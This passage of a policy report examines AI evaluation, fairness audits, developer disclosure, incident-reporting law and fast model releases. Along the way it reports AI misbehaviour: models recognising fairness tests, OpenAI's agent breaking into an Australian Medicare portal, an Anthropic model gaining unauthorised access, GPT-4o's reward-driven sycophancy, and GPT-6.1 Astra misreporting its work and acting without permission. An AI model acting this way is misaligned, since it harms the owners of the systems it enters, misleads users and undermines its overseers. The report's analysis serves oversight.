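| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight) | 64.2% | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |

GPT-6 Luna fails 16.4% of tasks in English and 31.1% in Amharic. An average over all users would hide this difference if most of them wrote in English. GPT-6 Luna also has larger gaps than its predecessor in three of the four languages, so a buyer can't assume an upgrade will help everyone. In one Bengali task, an agent found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item outside the user's limit. The study did not cover the strongest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

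Other tests show large gaps, though at least some are closing. In *Left Behind* (2026), models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The only model designed for many languages did worst in these two, and answered in a related but wrong language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that leading open-weight models scored above 88 out of 100 on translation between widely used languages but below 50 on languages with little training data. On the translation test in *M-GATE* (2026), the average score for such languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive models, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for widely used languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had less room to improve.

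Developers have some control over these gaps. Monjur and colleagues substantially improved open-weight models by training them on a small set of successful examples from the benchmark. The scarcity of Amharic text is a real obstacle, but developers also decide how much to spend on collecting more.

### Hiring and medicine

Name-based hiring tests now give very different results from the dialect tests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the candidate with a typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443. The difference is 2.12% of all pairs, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier experiment found among large American employers.

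Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, none significantly favoured white names, and most favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this and had only one model from 2023 for comparison.

Törnberg found the same contrast within a single study. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, but rated writers of African American English as much less hireable. He suggests that this is because developers correct the bias that auditors can see most easily. A company that tested its hiring tool only by swapping names could conclude that the tool was fair, or even favored minorities, when the tool was marking down applicants for their dialect.

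Models may also recognise the usual tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models to make decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. When asked to rank candidates who were identical except for their names, the models always declared a tie and usually described the request as a fairness test. They also always tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about race. Vohra and Ravikiran then disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least as large as any measured for race.

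*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 pain cases, changing only the patient's race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction, and all differences in pain ratings were within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioid decisions is weaker, because a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered much more than the patient's race or sex, with the same patient receiving the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

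Other medical audits have found differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often in some versions that identified the patient as LGBTQIA+. The two studies tested different models, groups and decisions, so finding no difference in pain ratings provides little evidence about recommendations for mental health assessments.

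Biased wording in a model's input can also bias its output. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that stigmatising language in medical notes moved nine models towards less intensive treatment. If doctors use such language more often about some groups, the model will pass on the inequality even if it treats every name alike, so a name-swapping test will miss it.

### Obstacles for general-purpose systems

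The developer of a foundation model has no fixed population, unlike a bank, which knows who applies for its loans and eventually learns which borrowers default. Base rates and the harm caused by each kind of error also differ between uses. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that this makes it impossible to guarantee fairness across everything a general-purpose model may do. It adds that a fair component does not guarantee a fair system. For example, a screening model that treats all text alike will still be unfair if it receives its text from a transcription model that garbles speech in one accent.

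This is a good argument against calling a foundation model "fair" without specifying the use, but a hospital can still test one triage tool on its own patients.

Such a test requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and most users never say. Without group labels, a model can still treat groups differently, as the dialect studies show, but the tester cannot check for those differences. Testers can guess people's groups from names or addresses, but wrong guesses hide part of the gap. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 5% and 15%, and the tester assigns 20% of each group to the other. The measured rates will be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7% and 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%, so a ten-point gap looks like a six-point gap.

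Often nobody knows the correct answer either. An employer never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, so it can't calculate how often its tool rejects good candidates.

Testing whether a model performs equally well for a small group can require a large sample. If a model errs on 5% of one group's requests and 6% of another's, a tester needs about 8,200 requests from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the second group makes up 2% of users, a random sample would have to include roughly 400,000 requests. Testers can use a smaller sample by recruiting more people from small groups, but they need labels showing who belongs to each group.

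Combining traits multiplies the number of groups to test. Two sexes, six racial groups and five age bands make 60. Testing race and sex separately is not enough, because Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that differences between men and women in emergency triage were larger in some racial groups than in others. The models they tested were mostly from 2024, and they generated all their scenarios from the records of about 200 patients. They also had to assume that sex should never affect the triage decision, which they admit is debatable in medicine.

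### Sensitive data in the EU

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and take steps against biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The Act does not specify which measure of equality to use. To test for bias against an ethnic or religious group, a provider usually needs to know who belongs to it, and European data-protection law generally forbids companies from processing that information. Bias by sex or age is easier to test for because neither is on the list of specially protected data.

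The Act therefore included an exception from the start. A provider of a high-risk system could use sensitive data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymous data would not work. The provider had to limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 kept strict conditions but extended the exception to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

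This helps developers of foundation models, whom the original exception covered only if their systems were high-risk. But it only gives them permission, and they still have to persuade users to reveal their ethnicity or religion. Many users have good reasons to refuse.

### The Pentagon's reversal

The US military has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2020 principle of equitable AI called for "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", as worded in *A Closer Look* by JAIC, then the Pentagon's AI centre. In a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with "objectively truthful" answers. Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that month, "Gone are the days of equitable AI," as reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

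The department reasons that training a model to serve social aims makes its answers less true, and that soldiers need true answers. The hiring studies give this some support. Models that favour applicants with Black or female names when nothing else differs are not neutral, and post-training is a plausible cause. Gao and colleagues conclude that neither the old bias nor its reversal is acceptable.

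The opposing view is that unequal error is a defect in reliability, whatever one thinks of social policy. An intelligence analyst who uses GPT-6 Luna on Amharic websites needs to know that the agent fails nearly twice as often there as it does in English. NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, itself calls for robust performance in varied circumstances, which could reasonably include different languages and dialects.

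These positions conflict less than the speeches suggest. The 2020 principle is about unintended bias and the 2026 memorandum is against deliberate tuning, so the department could forbid such tuning and still measure unintended bias. The department also does not seem to have formally withdrawn the principle. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, still describes the 2020 principles as the basis of the department's approach to responsible AI.

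People disagree mainly about how to correct bias. Developers usually do it by training the model further, which some may call fixing a fault and others ideological tuning. Where a task has a right answer, a test can settle the matter. For example, if further training raises a model's success rate in Amharic without lowering it elsewhere, the model has become more reliable. No such test exists for how "hireable" a person is, so people will continue to disagree about what a correction should aim for.

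### Is objectivity easier to measure?

The January memorandum gave the department's chief AI officer 90 days, until April 9, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI. It also calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to run the benchmarks. The department issued guidance for buyers on October 20. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that officials can adapt, with contract clauses and lists of documents that vendors must supply, rather than a test score. The guidance implements a 2025 executive order that requires language models to be truthful on factual questions, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan.

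A tester can measure the first two requirements by checking factual answers against a key and checking whether a model abstains when the evidence is incomplete. Neutrality is harder to measure, because somebody has to decide which questions have a settled answer and how to treat the others even-handedly. A tester could swap the political parties in a question and compare the answers, much as auditors swap names, but models might recognise that test too.

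Truthfulness and neutrality can also conflict, for the same reason that measures of fairness do. Suppose a model checks 1,000 claims from each of two parties, and 500 of the first party's claims are false but 200 of the second's. A perfect fact-checker will reject more of the first party's claims, so it will look partisan to anyone who expects equal rejection rates. Now suppose the model is imperfect. For both parties, it misses 20% of false claims, and 80% of the claims it rejects are false (a PPV of 0.8). It will then wrongly reject 20% of the first party's true claims and 5% of the second's. The first party could justly complain that its true claims are four times as likely to be rejected. An objectivity benchmark therefore has to state which errors it will equalise, just as an equity requirement does.

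## What developers disclose and what they withhold

Outsiders can test a finished model, but only its developer knows what data went into it, how often customers see it fail and whether its agents have broken into anything. Developers still largely decide how much of this to tell the public.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored AI companies on how much they make public. In the 2025 edition of their index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. For example, one indicator is whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, and another is whether it discloses its terms of use.

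The team invited 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. It collected public documents for six others, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies then had a week to dispute their scores or clarify their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

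The final average was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The averages by subject show where companies are most secretive:

| Subject | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% |
| Amount and kinds of use after release | 25% |
| Computing power and energy used | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
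| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release process | 69% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for customers and developers | 75% |

The scores for capabilities and risks obscure gaps in the published test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers. Only four companies both tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

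The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but this fall exaggerates the decline in transparency. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The old version gave a point for a description as vague as "text generation", while the new one requires developers to say which capabilities they specifically trained for. The 2025 index also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

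Some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Still, comparing companies within one year is more reliable than relying on the trend, because all 13 companies faced the same questions.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure depends heavily on a company's own choices. IBM earned every point for data and computing power, which shows that companies can disclose this information. IBM also has less to lose by disclosing it, since it estimates that its model cost only about $10 million. The companies thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it, which suggests that competition also affects disclosure.

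The index measures disclosure, not model quality, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean its model is more reliable than OpenAI's. The index also gives as many points for publishing terms of use as for publishing the overlap between training and test data.

The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* assesses what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models, based on a review of more than 150 documents. Its publisher, Partnership on AI, is a nonprofit that several AI companies helped found. The leading organisations had made significant progress in publishing how people use their models. The rest had made only limited progress in reporting incidents, and the public still does not know how common harms are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, for instance, but the frequency of most other misuse is unknown. Partnership on AI also found that companies increasingly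 share information in private.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has the broadest disclosure duties for general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
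- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

In the Commission's template for the summary, providers list the main data sets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. They do not have to list individual works, so an author could learn that a developer had copied a certain website, but not whether her own article was in the data.

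Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how, and its reporting deadlines vary by harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

In the United States, Congress has passed no general law of this kind, but three states have:

| Law | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
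| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state | In force since January 2026; reports due within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state | From January 1, 2027; reports due within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Commission an independent audit every year | Law takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

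Large developers, which New York defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

The reporting deadlines apply to few failures, because California defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The definition covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. A chatbot that gives thousands of people wrong medical advice would probably not qualify unless the harm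 reached that catastrophic scale.

### EU enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

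The Commission confirmed a week later that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models and others concerned copyright. The copyright requests went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had still not published a training-data summary a year after it became mandatory.

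On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

Two of the requests concern agents that attacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

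Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and a model that escapes from the company's test environment may not be on the market yet, though it can already do damage.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released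 to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia's public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
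| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator find out | 92 |

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have affected three other government systems.

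A 15-day deadline counted from August 12 would have required a report by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email, and a 72-hour deadline would have required one by August 15. But California's deadline probably did not apply, because the breach injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to inform California officials rather than the agency its agent had hacked. The EU's code likewise directs reports to European authorities.

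A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also does not shorten the time before discovery, which was the longest delay in this case. OpenAI had enough records to find the breach but found it only when it searched old runs. Better monitoring could have shortened those 54 days. The Australian government then took another nine days to tell its own leaders, partly because OpenAI had sent the news to an inbox meant for tips from the public.

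A rule covering this case would require a developer to notify the owner of any system its agent enters without permission, even if no one is hurt, and to contact someone who can act immediately. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have several reasons to withhold information, and each justifies a different amount of secrecy.

Leading developers have good reason to keep their training recipes as trade secrets, because a rival could use them to copy improvements without paying for the research. That reason is a poor one for withholding the overlap between training and test data, since disclosing it would reveal very little to a rival, though it might embarrass the company.

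Competitors can train their own models on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Detailed reasoning is more useful for this than short answers, which gives developers a reason to show customers only a summary of the reasoning. But the airline investigating its refund agent doesn't want to train a model, and a supplier could give it the reasoning for one disputed case under a contract that forbids using it for training.

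Companies withhold information about their training data because authors might sue them for copyright infringement. That risk is a poor reason for the public to accept the secrecy, since it may protect companies from claims they ought to pay.

Publishing a risk can expose a company to liability, because it gives injured customers proof that the company knew. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is partly why companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. A legal duty to report reduces the disadvantage to honest companies, because their competitors have to report too.

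**Security.** Attackers could use a detailed description of a model's weaknesses. But eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights from theft. Anthropic and Google had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

### Access for auditors

Companies could resolve many of these conflicts by showing confidential evidence to an independent auditor who publishes only conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gave a team from the nonprofit METR "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside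 auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Auditors with such access sometimes contradict the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher factor seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in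 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People who read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

#### The November redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, showed the limits of the arrangement. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

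METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

Readers can see these conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

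Anthropic had even more power over an earlier METR review, which covered a different part of the August report, on misalignment. The company could have vetoed publication entirely, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that it redacted nothing. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal version of the report, whereas the November team had seen a great deal of other data. Deeper access gives an auditor better evidence, but the company will also keep more of that evidence from being published.

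Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than most. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help competitors do the same and worsen the problem METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have been dangerous to publish.

Instead of publishing the evidence, a company could show it to a few more people in confidence. On November 27, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 and refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

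Each additional recipient gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models from it in March, and had probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Auditors therefore need better security, and perhaps inspections should take place on the company's premises, but these risks do not justify limiting access to a single organisation.

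#### Whether a trusted verdict is enough

A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because accountants agree on what a company's accounts should contain and how to check them. No such agreement exists for AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. If experts assess these risks in private, other researchers cannot find their mistakes or turn their methods into standards.

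Cotra has the better argument about questions as uncertain as the speed of AI research, where two competent auditors might read the same evidence differently. Her objection is weaker for simple facts that an auditor can check without much personal judgement, such as how many test questions appear in the training data or when a company discovered a breach. A private audit with a public result would work well for these, provided the company could not redact the result.

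### Disclosure to governments only

Governments can receive secrets without publishing them, and unlike most auditors they can act on what they learn. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

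The government has good reason to keep some test questions and results secret, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers. But it could publish which risks it tests for, which models it has tested and what happens when a model fails. Without these facts, a buyer does not know whether a released model passed a demanding test, an easy one or none.

A Senate bill from October would require more disclosure, again only to the government. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the proposal by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. They would have to:

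- disclose who has access to their model weights and training;
- report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that they are material;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

The bill's definition of a reportable event is better than California's in one way, because it includes cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without being prompted, even if no one was hurt. An incident like the Medicare breach could therefore qualify, but the company would report it to the Pentagon, which would have no obvious duty to tell Australia.

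The Pentagon is also a customer that wants new models quickly, so it may be reluctant to publicise a fault in a model it already uses. A hospital using the same model would learn of the fault only if the Pentagon or the developer chose to tell it.

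## Fast releases and constant changes

A hospital may already be using a different model by the time it hears about a fault in the old one. Test results apply only to the model tested, with the instructions, settings, tools and documents used in the test. If any of these change, the results no longer cover the system in use.

### What makes a different system

The airline's refund agent could change in at least five ways:

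| Change | Possible effect | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent interprets the same refund policy differently | The model's developer |
| New instructions | A request for a warmer tone also makes it more generous | The airline's engineers |
| New setting | It spends more or less effort on each case | Engineers or the developer |
| New tool | A higher payment limit turns small errors into expensive ones | The airline or a supplier |
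| New document | The policy search returns a different page | Anyone who edits policies |

The person who uploads a new baggage policy probably doesn't think they are changing an AI system. Changing a setting can also have surprising effects. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a review by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Neon scored 33.4% on a visual reasoning test at "high" effort but 28.0% at the highest setting.

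An update can change which tasks a model fails without changing its average score. Suppose the old and new models each solve 90 of 100 tasks, but the new one solves five that the old one failed and fails five that the old one solved. Staff who had learned to handle the old model's ten failures now face five new ones they don't know about.

Small risks also add up. If each change has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of 25 changes does so is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

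Proofs about the surrounding software still hold when the model changes. The airline has to rerun its tests for everything else, and it can do this only if it knows that something has changed.

### How fast models change, and how long developers test them

Google released Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on November 18, 2026. It scored one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's general index, cost about 17% less per task and finished about 40% sooner. Many customers would switch for the price alone. But a customer who needs a month to test a model would still have been testing one model when Google released the next.

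Little is public about how long developers test models before release. OpenAI's 2025 account of its process lists benchmark tests, sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations and trials with a small number of users, but gives no durations. California's and New York's laws set deadlines for reporting incidents but no minimum testing period. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though many questions remain about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

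One possible remedy is a minimum testing period. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, then wait before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults of more capable models take longer to appear. An auditor could allow an exception in an emergency, for example if the developer needed a corrected model to stop one already causing damage.

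### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. Benchmark results generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests in the launch process measured it. The company released the update because of the good benchmark and trial results, despite the testers' concerns.

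The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone favours the honest answer. If ratings count for 40% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training favours the flattering answer.

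OpenAI's user trials also rely partly on thumbs-up ratings. This made them a poor way to catch this fault, because a model that had learned to win users' approval would get good ratings.

OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

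OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned early trials with volunteers, and committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when metrics look good. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so businesses that relied on ChatGPT had little warning that their own tests were out of date. The company promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to describe their known limitations.

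In September 2026 OpenAI did cancel a launch over this kind of behaviour, the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less lazy but was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. A developer can therefore withhold a flawed model and still release new ones quickly.

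### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

Most customers can wait to use a new model until they have tested it. The Pentagon has made this harder for its own officials. In the Department of War's strategy memorandum of January 2026, Secretary Hegseth directed the chief AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A supplier that needs 60 days could lose a contract to one that needs 20, even if the slower supplier uses the extra time for testing.

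The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth argues that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Officials could still hold back a particular model, because the rule requires only arrangements that make deployment within 30 days possible. But the strategy's leading projects must report every month on how quickly they deploy, and the memorandum sets no matching measure of how thoroughly they test.

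NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, requires agencies both to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to carry out "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a good protection against unknowingly relying on evidence that no longer applies to the modified system, but someone has to assess each change before approving it, which takes time.

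Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that NSPM-11 treats speed and safety as parallel processes, whereas older policy required a system to pass one gate before moving to the next. Agencies can work this way if they have enough testers. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the memorandum neither specifies which office is responsible for assurance nor directs funding to it.

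The department's office for overseeing its responsible use of AI is also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. GAO also found that the council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete in April 2026. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem.

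The military services and defence agencies carry out most of the work, so the three people do not have to test everything themselves. But the division's job includes building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and the department reported 378 uses of AI in February, according to GAO.

### What 30 days of testing could show

Running the tests is the easy part, because they can run in parallel. Neon takes about 21 minutes and costs $6.44 per task on Artificial Analysis's index. At that speed, one copy of Neon would need 44 days to complete the 2,995 failure-free tests that support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but 100 copies would finish in about half a day.

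Checking the results takes much longer. The table assumes that an expert needs 20 minutes per result and works 168 hours in the month:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests | Cost of running Neon | Experts needed for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $1,900 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $19,300 | 6 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | $19.3 million | about 5,900 |

Thirty days is therefore enough to support a modest claim about one well-defined use. Three experts could check about 1,500 results in that time, enough to rule out a failure rate of roughly 1 in 500. This assumes they can spend the whole month testing and the model never fails. If it fails on day 25 and the developer changes its weights to fix the fault, the team has to start again with a new system.

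The testing workload grows quickly with the number of models. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the department went from one authorised supplier of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks to eight. If each supplier releases one model a quarter, which is much slower than Google's recent pace, the department will have 32 models a year to test. Supporting the 1-in-1,000 claim for all 32 in a single use would take about 16 full-time experts.

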